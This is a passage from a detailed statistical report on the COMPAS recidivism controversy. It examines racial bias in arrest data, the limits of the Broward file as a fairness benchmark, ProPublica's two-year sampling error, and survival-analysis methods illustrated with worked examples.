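| **Aggravated assault** | 44% | 62% |
| **Simple assault** | 43% | 57% |
| **All** | 42% | 56% |

White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for every type of crime, the opposite of what critics of arrest data usually suggest. Most of this gap comes from differences between places. In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders than for Black offenders. Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's cases with Black offenders and 5% of those with white offenders, and only 26% of simple assaults there led to an arrest, compared with 54% in the Nashville area. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

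Fogliato and colleagues then adjusted for the police force, the state and the circumstances of each crime. The odds of arrest remained about 27% higher for white offenders in robberies and 3% to 4% higher in assaults, with no significant difference for rape or murder. The researchers warn against relying on any of these estimates, because the race effect changed in size and even direction with the mix of cases. For simple assaults with Black victims, for example, white offenders appeared less likely to be arrested.

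The low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders could be because police devote less effort to crimes against Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and some of the variation may come from how police forces record crimes.

The results may not apply to Broward, because Florida is not among the 16 states. Differences between distant cities cannot distort a comparison within one county, although differences between its neighbourhoods could. The FBI data also include only crimes that the police knew about.

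For drug crime, however, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures showing that Black people made up 29% of arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. By those figures, Black users were arrested at nearly three times the rate of other users. Some of the gap could reflect differences in how often, where or in what quantity people used or sold drugs, but it is large enough to matter when rearrest is used to measure reoffending.

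A threefold gap in arrests would not make Black users three times as likely to have at least one arrest in two years. Suppose two people each commit ten crimes, and one has a 10% chance of arrest for each crime while the other has a 20% chance. Their chances of at least one arrest are 65% and 89%. A yes-or-no outcome therefore understates any difference in policing among frequent offenders.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite a meta-analysis in which Black suspects were more likely than white suspects to be arrested. This is compatible with the FBI data, because deciding whether to arrest a suspect is a separate stage from finding one. Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger came closest to isolating that decision by comparing Black and white partners in the same crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite their study as estimating that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people for an offence,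 while Fogliato and colleagues describe its result as "slightly more likely".

ProPublica's main outcome combines all these kinds of crime, from robbery to driving with an expired licence, so the net effect on the racial gap in Broward is unknown. Over-arrest is a more serious concern for the general recidivism score than for the violence score.

### The Broward file as a benchmark

Computer scientists often use the Broward file to test new fairness methods that have little to do with courts. They train a model on it, apply their method and report how much the gap between groups shrinks. Bao and colleagues advise against this. A method that equalises error rates on recorded arrests may not equalise them for actual crimes, and researchers cannot use the file to check whether it does.

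Bao and colleagues also object, as noted earlier, that the two-year follow-up can run past the end of the case and that outcomes are missing for people whom a judge keeps in jail. They add that race labels can be unreliable, citing a study in which officers recorded race consistently only for people designated as Black. The Broward file also treats Hispanic as a race instead of an ethnicity.

Bao and colleagues blame publishing habits for the COMPAS dataset's popularity. It is free and includes race, and reviewers may reject a paper that omits the usual comparison. Researchers sometimes add such an experiment in less than a week while answering reviewers. One of Bao's co-authors repeatedly saw manuscripts that treated a high-risk prediction as the desirable result for a defendant because it is labelled "positive" in the data. Bao and colleagues recommend testing methods on well-designed simulations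 and working with criminal justice researchers on questions about real courts.

The warning has had some effect. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in this field, repeats it, and a fairness package on the R Project site distributes the file with a notice discouraging its use as a benchmark. But some papers still use the file. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms but uses it to allow comparison with an earlier method, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses it as a real-world case study.

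Comparing two methods on the same data can still show which better fits recorded arrests, but not which would be fairer in court. The objection is weaker against ProPublica, which was investigating Broward itself, though its results are also about arrests.

### Do fairness constraints make predictions worse?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are more optimistic, arguing that if arrest data are biased, a model forced to treat groups more equally might predict crime just as well or better, even if it predicts arrests less well. Researchers usually find that this constraint makes a model less accurate, as in the estimates of extra violent crime discussed earlier, but they measure accuracy using arrests.

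#### Race and the score

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai first try to show that race affects COMPAS scores, using 60,789 scores from all three scales. One method gives extra weight to people who are unusual for their racial group, so that the groups have similar characteristics. Another pairs similar people of different races. A third, called a causal forest, uses many decision trees to split people into similar subgroups and compares scores within them. They report that scores were 12% to 19% higher for Black people than for otherwise similar people.

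These methods can identify an effect of race only if they account for everything else that differs between the groups and affects the score. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history and socioeconomic status, but their list of variables includes age, sex, marital status and custody status, and no measure of prior offences, income or employment. COMPAS uses criminal history directly, so the remaining gap could come from differences in people's criminal records.

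They also treat the gap as evidence of biased arrests, noting that another study found a similar racial gap, of 11%, in pretrial detention. Neither figure measures whether the police arrest equally guilty people at different rates, and the similar size of the two gaps is weak evidence that they have the same cause.

#### Bias from the data and bias from the model

To separate the two sources of bias, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression to reproduce the high and low COMPAS labels. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be labelled high risk in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. On the article's scale, where 0 means equal treatment, the disparity rose from 0.518 to 0.625.

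Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make an arithmetic error when they attribute 79% of the final disparity to the data and 21% to the model. The disparity grew by 21% of its original size, so the increase is 17% of the final disparity and the data account for the other 83%.

A yes-or-no model can widen a gap between groups just by rounding. Suppose there are two types of defendant, and 60% of the first type and 30% of the second have high scores. A model that gives one answer for each type will label all of the first type high risk and none of the second. If half of Black defendants and a quarter of other defendants are of the first type, 45% of Black defendants and 37.5% of the others actually have high scores, a ratio of 1.2. The model labels 50% and 25% high risk, a ratio of 2.

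COMPAS produces ten scores and does not have to round in this way. The regression imitates COMPAS's output without using criminal history, so it cannot show how much bias COMPAS adds to arrest data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that they tested common models and not COMPAS itself. They still infer that COMPAS amplifies bias at least as much as those models because it is less accurate, but lower accuracy does not imply greater amplification.

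#### What the constraints did

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then applied two constraints: statistical parity in the share of each group labelled low risk, and error-rate balance. They checked the results against two-year rearrests, using the corrected file of 6,216 people from *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*. The counts below combine all races and cover 1,244 people, of whom 441 were rearrested.

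| | Before parity | After parity | Before error-rate balance | After error-rate balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled high risk** | 300 | 23 | 431 | 219 |
| **Wrongly labelled high risk** | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| **Rearrested but labelled low risk** | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| **Accuracy** | 74% | 66% | 77% | 76% |

The parity model treats the groups equally by labelling almost everyone low risk, and it identifies only 20 of the 441 people who were rearrested. Labelling everyone low risk would have been 65% accurate, so the model is barely better than no tool. This result does not show that a useful prediction tool can satisfy parity without predicting less well, though a county might have good reasons to release nearly everybody.

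The second experiment supports their case better. Accuracy hardly changed, and the racial gap in false positive rates fell from 17 percentage points to 5. That result does not depend on any theory about biased arrests. However, the model also labelled half as many people high risk, which would reduce false positives in any group, and it missed 110 more people who were rearrested. Its error rates were also still unequal, as it missed 51% of the Black people who were rearrested and 72% of the others.

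#### What the argument assumes

Whether those extra misses matter depends on how much crime the arrest data leave out. Suppose a court has room to detain 400 people from Groups E and F. If it ranks people by risk of arrest, it detains the 400 higher-risk people in Group F, whereas under parity it detains 200 from each group.

| | 400 from Group F | 200 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| **Detainees the police would have arrested** | 224 | 196 |
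| **Detainees who would have offended, if both groups offend at 40%** | 280 | 280 |
| **Detainees who would have offended, if the groups offend at 30% and 40%** | 280 | 245 |

According to the arrest data, the court makes 28 fewer correct predictions under parity. In the second row, this loss isn't real, because the court stops just as many offenders with parity as without it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have this situation in mind, and their reasoning is sound there.

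The third row assumes that the police arrest 80% of offenders in both groups. The recorded base rates are again 24% and 32%, but the gap now comes from a difference in offending, and parity releases 35 more offenders. Both sets of assumptions produce the same arrest data, so the argument depends on an assumption about true offending that cannot be tested with those data.

In the 1,244 cases, police rearrested 42% of Black people and 29% of the others. If unequal chances of arrest explained the whole difference, Black reoffenders would have to be about one and a half times as likely to be caught as other reoffenders. That is conceivable for drug crimes, but much less so for violent crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that a constraint could correct too much or too little, but do not estimate which happened in their experiments.

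A fairness constraint applied to rearrest data can make a tool less fair. The original tool for groups E and F had equal error rates in predicting crimes, but its recorded false positive rate was lower in Group F. Equalising the recorded rates would mean labelling relatively more people in Group F as higher risk, which would hurt the group that the police already arrest more often. Fogliato and colleagues similarly warn that correcting a tool using only rearrest data may make it more biased as a measure of reoffending.

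### Arrests for violent crime

If drug and other minor arrests are the main problem, a tool could predict only arrests for violence. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves argue that courts should care about violent crime, and the earlier estimates of the downsides of fairness requirements already used violent rearrest. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who studied the federal risk tool, called arrests for violence "the most unbiased criterion" available. The criminologists Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded that these arrests could measure who commits violent crime with almost no racial bias.

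Supporters of this view cite three kinds of evidence. When victims describe their attackers in national surveys, the racial mix is roughly the same as in arrest records. Studies of crimes known to the police have found lower arrest rates for Black offenders than for white ones. The police also have less discretion over serious violence than over minor offences.

Fogliato and colleagues reply that matching averages do not make arrests reliable for every kind of offender or place. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further, citing research that finds Black people do not commit more violent crime after accounting for poverty, neighbourhood and policing. That research may help explain differences in violence, but it does not show that the arrest records are wrong, because a group's base rate includes the effects of poverty.

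In Broward, 13.9% of Black defendants and 9.1% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. For arrest practices alone to produce this gap, Black violent offenders would have to be about one and a half times as likely to be caught as white ones. In the 16 states, they were only three quarters as likely to be caught, and within cities such as Memphis they were about equally likely. Biased arrests are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, although nobody has tested this in Broward.

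Violent arrests are still a poor measure of violent crime. If victims report two in five violent crimes and the police make an arrest in about half of those cases, one violent crime in five leads to an arrest. Arrest rates also vary by offence. Across all incidents in the 16 states, including those with several victims or offenders, 24% of reported rapes and 50% of reported aggravated assaults led to an arrest. A tool trained on arrests would therefore give someone likely to commit rape about half the score of someone equally likely to commit an aggravated assault.

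## How time-to-reoffence models work

An analyst needs two years of records to find out whether someone was rearrested within two years. ProPublica had less than that for many Broward defendants, and the way it chose whom to keep inflated the rearrest rate. Survival models avoid this problem because they predict the time until rearrest and can include people with shorter records. The name comes from medicine, where researchers use the same models for the time until death.

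### The error in ProPublica's two-year file

ProPublica's court records ended on 1 April 2016, so only defendants scored by 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica kept everyone with two full years of follow-up, and also anyone rearrested within two years, whose two-year outcome was already known even if their follow-up was shorter. As a result, a defendant scored in October 2014 could enter the file only if they were rearrested.

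In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Matias Barenstein found 998 people in the file who were scored after the cutoff, all of whom were rearrested. The corrected figures below exclude them.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| **Base rate** | 3,251 ÷ 7,214 = 45.1% | 2,253 ÷ 6,216 = 36.2% |
| **False positive rate** | 1,282 ÷ 3,963 = 32.3% | 1,282 ÷ 3,963 = 32.3% |
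| **False negative rate** | 1,216 ÷ 3,251 = 37.4% | 841 ÷ 2,253 = 37.3% |
| **Higher-risk label correct** | 2,035 ÷ 3,317 = 61.4% | 1,412 ÷ 2,694 = 52.4% |
| **Low-risk label correct** | 2,681 ÷ 3,897 = 68.8% | 2,681 ÷ 3,522 = 76.1% |

The correction cannot change the false positive rate, because that rate covers only people without a rearrest and the correction removes none of them. All 998 people it removes had a rearrest, so the false negative rate could have changed. It hardly did, because 62% of them had a higher-risk label, compared with 63% of the other people with a rearrest.

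Predictive values are calculated from both people who reoffended and people who did not, so they change when the 998 people are removed. All 998 reoffended, which means the label was correct for the 623 labelled higher-risk and wrong for the 375 labelled low-risk. Removing them therefore lowers the share of higher-risk labels that are correct and raises the share of low-risk labels that are correct.

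The same thing happens within each race.

| | Black, ProPublica | Black, corrected | White, ProPublica | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base rate** | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| **False negative rate** | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| **Higher-risk label correct** | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| **Low-risk label correct** | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |

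ProPublica's main finding therefore stands. The higher-risk label is still correct more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, but the gap grows from four percentage points to six, which slightly weakens Northpointe's claim of predictive parity. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the error when they reanalysed the data.

The correction also makes COMPAS look less useful overall. At a cutoff of 5, its accuracy stays at about 66%, but labelling everyone low risk would be right for 64% of the people in the corrected file, compared with 55% in ProPublica's.

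A smaller imbalance remains because ProPublica required people without a rearrest, but not those with one, to have spent two years out of jail and prison. Barenstein tried to reduce this imbalance with an earlier cutoff, 15 January 2014, and the rearrest rate was practically the same at 36.3%.

The larger drawback of a cutoff is that it discards data. ProPublica had usable records for 10,331 people, and the corrected file leaves out 40% of them.

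### Censoring, the survival curve and the hazard

Suppose COMPAS scored a defendant in October 2014 and the records end in April 2016 with no rearrest. The analyst knows only that the time to rearrest is longer than 18 months, and can't tell whether a rearrest followed in the next six months. This is called censoring, which means that observation ends before any rearrest.

Survival data therefore contain two facts about the outcome for each person: how long the observation lasted, and whether it ended in a rearrest or in censoring. Zhang and Weiss (2022), in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, set out the two quantities that analysts estimate from such data. The survival curve, S(t), is the probability of having had no rearrest by time t. The hazard, h(t), is the rate of rearrest at time t among people who have not yet had one. If T is the time of rearrest and Δt is a very short interval,

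h(t) ≈ probability that T falls between t and t + Δt, given no rearrest before t, ÷ Δt

The approximation becomes exact as the interval shrinks to zero. Either quantity determines the other. If H(t) is the hazard added up from the start to time t, then

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

This formula can show whether the risk of rearrest changes over time. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) gives rates of new charges in Broward of 21.8% at six months and 45.5% at two years. The accumulated hazard is −ln(0.782) = 0.246 at six months and −ln(0.545) = 0.607 at two years. The average hazard therefore fell from 4.1% a month in the first six months to 2.0% a month in the next eighteen. In Kentucky, where the rates were 5.7% and 20.4%, the average hazard barely fell, from 1.0% a month to 0.9%.

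Using censored people in this way assumes that, at each moment, the people who leave observation have the same future risk as similar people who remain. This is mostly safe in Broward, because the records ended on the same date for everyone. Deaths and moves out of Florida are harder to handle, since ProPublica's data don't record them. Barenstein notes that someone who left the state and committed a crime elsewhere might never reappear in the file, and such a person would appear not to have reoffended.

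### A survival curve for six people

The Kaplan-Meier method is the standard way to estimate a survival curve. A reader can calculate the curve by hand for six invented defendants, two of whom are censored.

| | Months from score to end of records | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada** | 15 | Rearrest in month 4 |
| **Ben** | 10 | No rearrest, censored at month 10 |
| **Cal** | 30 | Rearrest in month 12 |
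| **Dee** | 18 | No rearrest, censored at month 18 |
| **Eli** | 33 | Rearrest in month 26 |
| **Fay** | 36 | Rearrest in month 30 |

At each rearrest, the analyst counts the people at risk, meaning those still under observation with no rearrest so far, and works out the share who get past that point. Multiplying the shares together gives the curve:

S(t) = product of (1 − rearrests ÷ people at risk) over all rearrest times up to t

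| Month | At risk | Share who get past it | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 6 | 5/6 | 83.3% |
| **12** | 4 | 3/4 | 62.5% |
| **26** | 2 | 1/2 | 31.3% |
| **30** | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Ben counts among the six people at risk in month 4 but not among the four in month 12. He adds to the estimate while the records cover him, then drops out without counting as a success or a failure. The curve changes only when someone is rearrested, so at two years it is still at 62.5% and the estimated rearrest rate is 37.5%.

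ProPublica's rule would keep Ada and Cal because they were rearrested early, and Eli and Fay because their records cover two years. Two of those four people were rearrested within two years, so the rate would be 50%. Barenstein's correction would also drop Ada, whose records cover only 15 months, leaving one rearrest among three people, or 33%. In the real data, Barenstein's Kaplan-Meier estimates of the two-year rate were 46% from ProPublica's file, 37% from the corrected file and 34% from all 10,331 people.

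The end of a survival curve is easy to misread. This one falls to zero at month 30 only because Fay was the last person left, so we can infer very little from the drop about what happens to defendants after 30 months.

### The Cox model

A Kaplan-Meier curve describes a group. To relate the hazard to a person's characteristics, most researchers use the proportional hazards model that the statistician David Cox published in 1972:

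h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are characteristics such as age or a COMPAS label, and the b's are weights that the analyst estimates. The baseline hazard, h₀(t), is the hazard for someone whose x's are all zero. It can rise or fall over time in any way, but the model assumes that each characteristic multiplies it by a factor that stays constant over time.

Cox's method estimates the weights without knowing the baseline. At each rearrest it takes the people then at risk and asks how likely it was that this person, out of all of them, would be the one. The baseline hazard is the same for everyone at that moment, so it cancels out:

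probability that it was person i = e^(b × xᵢ) ÷ sum of e^(b × xⱼ) over everyone at risk

The partial likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the rearrests, and the estimate of b is the value that makes it largest. Censored people never appear in the numerator, but they are included in the sum in the denominator for as long as they remain under observation.

Suppose Ada, Dee and Eli had high scores (x = 1) and Ben, Cal and Fay had low ones (x = 0). A high score multiplies the hazard by r = e^b.

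| Month | Rearrest | At risk | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | Ada, high | 3 high, 3 low | r ÷ (3r + 3) |
| **12** | Cal, low | 2 high, 2 low | 1 ÷ (2r + 2) |
| **26** | Eli, high | 1 high, 1 low | r ÷ (r + 1) |
| **30** | Fay, low | 1 low | 1 |

The product is r² ÷ 6(r + 1)³, which is largest when r = 2. The estimated hazard ratio is therefore 2, meaning that at any moment, among people not yet rearrested, high scorers are rearrested at twice the rate of low scorers. With only six people, the evidence is very weak. The partial likelihood is 0.025 at r = 2 and 0.021 at r = 1, so the data are nearly as compatible with no difference between the groups as with a twofold difference.

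A hazard ratio of 2 does not make a rearrest within two years twice as likely. Under the model,

survival of high scorers = (survival of low scorers)^r

If 80% of low scorers have no rearrest after two years, then 0.8², or 64%, of high scorers have none. The rearrest rates are therefore 20% for low scorers and 36% for high scorers, a ratio of 1.8. This ratio gets closer to 1 as the follow-up gets longer, because in this model everyone is eventually rearrested.

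### ProPublica's Cox model

ProPublica fitted a Cox model to 10,314 Broward defendants, with the COMPAS category as the only predictor. The coefficients were 1.250 for a high score and 0.796 for a medium one, which give hazard ratios of about 3.5 and 2.2 relative to a low score. The published standard errors give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 3.2 to 3.8 and 2.0 to 2.4. Northpointe's own validation study, which used the same technique, had found a ratio of 5.6 for high scores.

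ProPublica said people with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend, which confuses the hazard with the probability. In Barenstein's corrected file, 24% of people labelled low-risk were rearrested within two years. Applying the hazard ratios to that figure gives 45% for medium scores and 61% for high scores, so high scorers were about 2.6 times as likely as low scorers to be rearrested in that period.

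#### Time in jail

ProPublica removed people from the risk set while they were in jail. People in jail have little chance of a new arrest, so counting those months as time at risk would make people who spent long periods there look law-abiding. Since people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail, it would also make high scores look less predictive than they are.

ProPublica's data file splits each person's follow-up into intervals that leave out time in jail. Suppose a defendant leaves jail 10 days after the score, is back in jail from day 100 to day 160, and is rearrested on day 200. The file has one row for days 10 to 100, with no rearrest, and another for days 160 to 200, ending in the rearrest. Because some people have more than one interval, the file has 13,344 rows for 10,314 people.

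Northpointe objected that some of these intervals overlapped. The objection is correct in principle, because a person with two rows for the same day counts twice among the people at risk. ProPublica replied that this affected only four of the 10,985 people in its file for violent recidivism, and that leaving them out would not change the results. When Berkeley D-Lab reran the analysis, it also had to remove 32 rows, also a tiny share of the total, in which errors in the jail data put the end of an interval before its start.

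#### Concordance

ProPublica used the concordance index to measure how well the scores ranked people. This is the share of comparable pairs in which the person with the earlier rearrest had the higher score, with tied scores counting as half. A pair is comparable only if the shorter of the two times ended in a rearrest. Ben and Cal are not comparable, because nobody knows whether Ben had a rearrest in month 11.

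Nine of the fifteen pairs among the six invented defendants are comparable. The scores put four of them in the right order and two in the wrong order, and the other three are ties. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so the concordance is (4 + 1.5) ÷ 9, or 61%.

For the real defendants, concordance was 63.6% with the three COMPAS categories and 66.4% with the ten scores, which produce fewer ties. It was 65.1% for the violence score. Northpointe reported 68% in its own study.

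ProPublica pointed out that its results for general recidivism fell short of 0.70, the level Northpointe treated as satisfactory. But that threshold is for the AUC, on which the same score usually does better. The AUC compares people who were rearrested with people who were not. Concordance also includes pairs in which both people were rearrested, for example in months 3 and 20. Such a pair counts as correct if the person rearrested first had the higher score. A score that predicted whether people would reoffend, but not when, would get only about half of those pairs right. Flores and colleagues found an AUC of about 0.70 for Broward defendants with the same ten scores, so much of the shortfall probably comes from the choice of measure. For the same reason, 66.4% is not directly comparable with the AUCs of 0.69 to 0.82 that *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national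 database* lists from seven earlier studies of general recidivism.

ProPublica also fitted a version of the model that let the effect of the score differ by race, which is relevant to fairness over time.

### People who never reoffend

Many standard survival models assume that everyone will eventually have the event, which is true of death but not of rearrest. In 1977 the criminologists Michael Maltz and Richard McCleary introduced their field to split-population models, also called cure models, in which some people never reoffend.

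Schmidt and Witte (1987), in *Predicting Criminal Recidivism Using "Split Population" Survival Time Models*, developed the idea with data on people who left North Carolina's prisons in 1977 and 1978. The outcome was a return to prison in the state, which is narrower than rearrest. They followed 4,618 people with complete records for 70 to 81 months, fitted their models to 1,540 of them and tested the predictions on the other 3,078.

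The model has two parts. A share δ of people will return at some point, and G(t) is the proportion of those people who have done so by time t. The survival curve for the whole group is then

S(t) = (1 − δ) + δ × (1 − G(t))

The first term is the share of people who will never return, and the second is the share who will but have not yet. Someone who returned contributes δ × g(t) to the likelihood, where g(t) is the rate at which eventual returners come back at time t. Someone who has not returned by the end of the records contributes S(t), because the analyst cannot tell which group that person belongs to.

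In North Carolina, the hazard of returning to prison rose in the first months after release and then fell quickly. Part of the rise may be due to the delay between a crime and a prison sentence, which could not be separated out in the data. Models that assumed everyone would eventually return fitted badly. With a lognormal curve, the largest gap between the predicted and actual share who had returned was 3.7 percentage points. Allowing for some people never returning cut the gap to 0.5 points. The estimate of δ, the share who would ever return, was 45%, whereas the ordinary lognormal model implied that 78% would return within 25 years.

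In the split model, the hazard can fall even if nobody becomes less likely to reoffend. Suppose that of 100 people released, 45 will eventually return, 36 of them in the first three years. Only 9 of the 64 people still out will ever return, so the chance of an eventual return has dropped from 45% to 14%. The hazard in Broward could have halved after six months for the same reason, although people may also become less likely to offend as they get older or settle down.

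The model's weakness is that seven years of records cannot distinguish a person who would return after fifteen years from one who would never return. The 45% therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve, although Schmidt and Witte cite studies with very long follow-up that point to a rate of about half.

Schmidt and Witte also let both parts of the model depend on a person's characteristics. Race, sex and hard drug use affected only whether people returned, while having served time for a felony or a property crime affected only how soon. Age, previous imprisonment, time served and alcohol problems affected both. The timing results are less secure, because age, previous imprisonment and alcohol problems no longer affected timing when the researchers used a different curve.

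Longer records do not always solve this problem. *A Bayesian Mixture Cure Rate Model for Estimating Short-Term and Long-Term Recidivism* used 21 years of follow-up. Men whose victims were under 16 had 38% higher odds of never reoffending. The hazard ratio for the timing of reoffending was 1.07, but its 95% range of 0.31 to 3.85 is too wide to show whether the timing differed.

### Competing events

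Some people leave observation before any rearrest because they die or because a parole officer sends them back to custody for breaking the conditions of their release. Death and return to custody are competing events, since they prevent the rearrest under study.

Treating a competing event as ordinary censoring gives a misleading rearrest rate. In a group of 100 people on parole, for example, the police rearrest 20 in the first year, and at the end of that year 20 others go back to custody for breaking their conditions. In the second year the police rearrest 12 of the remaining 60. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival is 80% × 80% = 64%, which implies a rearrest rate of 36%, but the police rearrested only 32 of the 100.

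The cumulative incidence avoids this by multiplying the chance of rearrest in each period by the share of people still out at the start of it:

(100% × 20/100) + (60% × 12/60) = 32%

A county planning jail space needs the 32%, because it will keep sending people back to custody. The 36% estimates how many people would reoffend if the county stopped sending them back, but it is only valid if the 20 people in custody were no riskier than the other 60. That is doubtful, since parole officers probably send back the people who worry them most.

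Models can also treat different kinds of crime as competing risks. *Competing Risks Analysis on Times to Commit Crimes* (2008) models three types of crime, each with its own time to arrest, and the shortest of the three determines what the next arrest is for. Other studies, such as *General and violent recidivism of former forensic psychiatric patients in Finland*, treat death as censoring. If many patients die during follow-up, that method will overstate the share who go on to offend.

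An unrecorded death causes the opposite error. Schmidt and Witte could not tell which former prisoners had died or left North Carolina, so they counted these people as not having returned to prison. They warn that any characteristic linked to early death or moving away will falsely appear to protect against a return to prison.

### Do survival models predict better?

*Optimizing predictive performance of criminal recidivism models using registration data* (Tollenaar and van der Heijden, 2019) is the most thorough comparison of methods on criminal records in this report. It uses Dutch conviction records, including samples of 20,000 people each for general and violent reoffending, and data on the two groups of North Carolina prisoners studied in *Predicting Recidivism Using Survival Models* (Schmidt and Witte, 1988). It tests yes-or-no models on whether people were reconvicted or returned to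 prison within four years, and survival models on the time until that happened.

Few survival models did better than the Cox model. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, was very slightly better on the Dutch data for general and violent offences, and clearly better on the earlier North Carolina group. Random survival forests, which average many large trees, did worse, and the gap widened as the follow-up grew longer. Similarly, among the yes-or-no models, logistic regression did about as well as machine learning on most of the data.

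To give the simple models a fair chance, Tollenaar and van der Heijden transformed variables such as the number of previous convictions, whose effect levels off as convictions accumulate, before fitting. They suspect that many studies that found machine learning superior had skipped this step. The results for forests may not carry over to other fields. In *Comparison of the Cox proportional hazards model and Random Survival Forest algorithm*, Graf and colleagues (2025) used clinical trial data and found that forests usually ranked patients better than the Cox model, although the Cox model's probabilities could be better calibrated.

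Neither comparison was between a survival model and a yes-or-no model predicting the same outcome. The closest evidence is the accuracy Schmidt and Witte achieved in 1987 when they used a Cox model to pick the 1,127 people in their test group most likely to return to prison.

| | Returned | Did not return |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted to return** | 595 | 532 |
| **Predicted not to return** | 540 | 1,411 |

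They report a "false positive rate" of 47%, but this is the share of people predicted to return who stayed out (532 ÷ 1,127). The positive predictive value is therefore 53%, with a base rate of 37%. In the corrected Broward file, COMPAS has a positive predictive value of 52%, with a base rate of 36%. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in place, period and outcome, but it gives no sign that modelling time made prediction much more accurate.

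Schmidt and Witte did better than several earlier studies and credited their more sophisticated model. Differences in data and base rates could also explain the improvement. They still thought the errors too common to justify keeping people in prison because of a prediction. Even among the 31 people with the highest predicted risk, 16% did not return to prison. They found it easier to identify people who would stay out. Among the tenth of the test group with the lowest predicted risk, 13% returned.

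Their split models produced rather different probabilities from the Cox model but ranked people in almost the same order. This may explain why switching to survival models changes accuracy so little. A label or cutoff that flags a fixed share of people depends only on the ranking, and the ranking depends mainly on facts such as age and criminal record, which any of the models can use.

#### What they gain

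The first advantage of time-to-reoffence models is that they use all the data. ProPublica's Cox model included about 4,100 people whom the corrected two-year file leaves out. More data make estimates more precise, which matters most for small groups and rare offences.

A yes-or-no analysis can recover some of this advantage by weighting people. At two years, the outcome is known for Ada, Cal, Eli and Fay but not for Ben and Dee. Ada counts as one person, because nobody had been censored by month 4. Ben was censored at month 10, when five people were still under observation, so Cal, who remained, counts as 1 ÷ (4/5) = 1.25 people. Dee was censored at month 18, when three people were still under observation, so Eli and Fay each count as 1 ÷ (4/5 × 2/3) = 1.875 people. The weights add up to six, and the weighted rearrest rate is (1 + 1.25) ÷ 6, or 37.5%, which equals the Kaplan-Meier estimate.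 Tollenaar and van der Heijden used weights of this kind to score their survival models at fixed dates.

Another method splits survival data into one row per person for every month at risk, and each row records whether the person was rearrested that month. Ada would have four rows, with a rearrest in the last, and Ben would have ten rows with none. The six defendants would have 100 rows and four rearrests between them. The rows can also include facts that change over time, such as whether someone has a job. Wheeler's *Discrete time survival models in python* explains that an analyst can then use logistic regression or any other method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

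The second gain is that a survival model can estimate risk over any period. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* used yes-or-no models for six kinds of offence at six months and two years, twelve prediction tasks in all. One survival model for each kind of offence could have covered both periods and any length of time between them. This would suit pretrial decisions, where the period that matters may be a few months.

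In an ordinary Cox model with fixed characteristics, people's probabilities of reoffending change from one date to another, but their order by risk stays the same. Split models can reverse the order. Suppose one person has a 30% chance of ever reoffending, and half of that risk falls in the first six months. Another has a 60% chance, but only a fifth of that risk falls in the same period. The first person has the higher risk at six months, 15% against 12%, and is the greater concern if the trial is six months away. A parole board looking several years ahead would be more concerned about the second.

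## Race and fairness over the follow-up period

A survival model gives a probability of rearrest within any follow-up period, so anyone checking its predictions for fairness has to choose a period. Nearly everyone in the COMPAS dispute used two years, but the racial gap in errors can be quite different over other periods.

### Error gaps at different dates

Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, write both sides' criteria in terms of the time to rearrest. ProPublica's false positive rate becomes the chance of a medium or high label among people whose time to rearrest is longer than two years. Predictive parity becomes an equal chance, among people with the same label, that the time is two years or less. Any other date t could replace the two years. The base rate at that date is p(t) = 1 − S(t), where S(t) is the group's survival curve, and Chouldechova's identity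 turns into

FPR(t) = (1 − S(t))/S(t) × (1 − PPV(t))/PPV(t) × (1 − FNR(t))

If the two groups' survival curves differ at date t, an imperfect tool cannot have both equal predictive values and equal error rates across the groups at that date. It can have both only at dates when the curves meet. This result is derived from Chouldechova's identity and is not a published finding, but it needs no new assumptions, because at any single date each person either has or has not reoffended.

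The size of the gap changes with the follow-up date, even if the tool stays the same. In the earlier example, 70 of the 100 people in Group A and 30 of the 100 in Group B had the higher-risk label. In both groups, the police rearrested 60% of the people with that label and 20% of the others within two years. Suppose the hazard for each label is constant over time, so each label carries the same chance of rearrest in both groups at every date.

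| | Six months | Two years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base rate, Group A** | 16% | 48% | 70% |
| **Base rate, Group B** | 10% | 32% | 50% |
| **False positive rate, Group A** | 66% | 54% | 37% |
| **False positive rate, Group B** | 26% | 18% | 10% |
| **False negative rate, Group A** | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| **False negative rate, Group B** | 38% | 44% | 50% |

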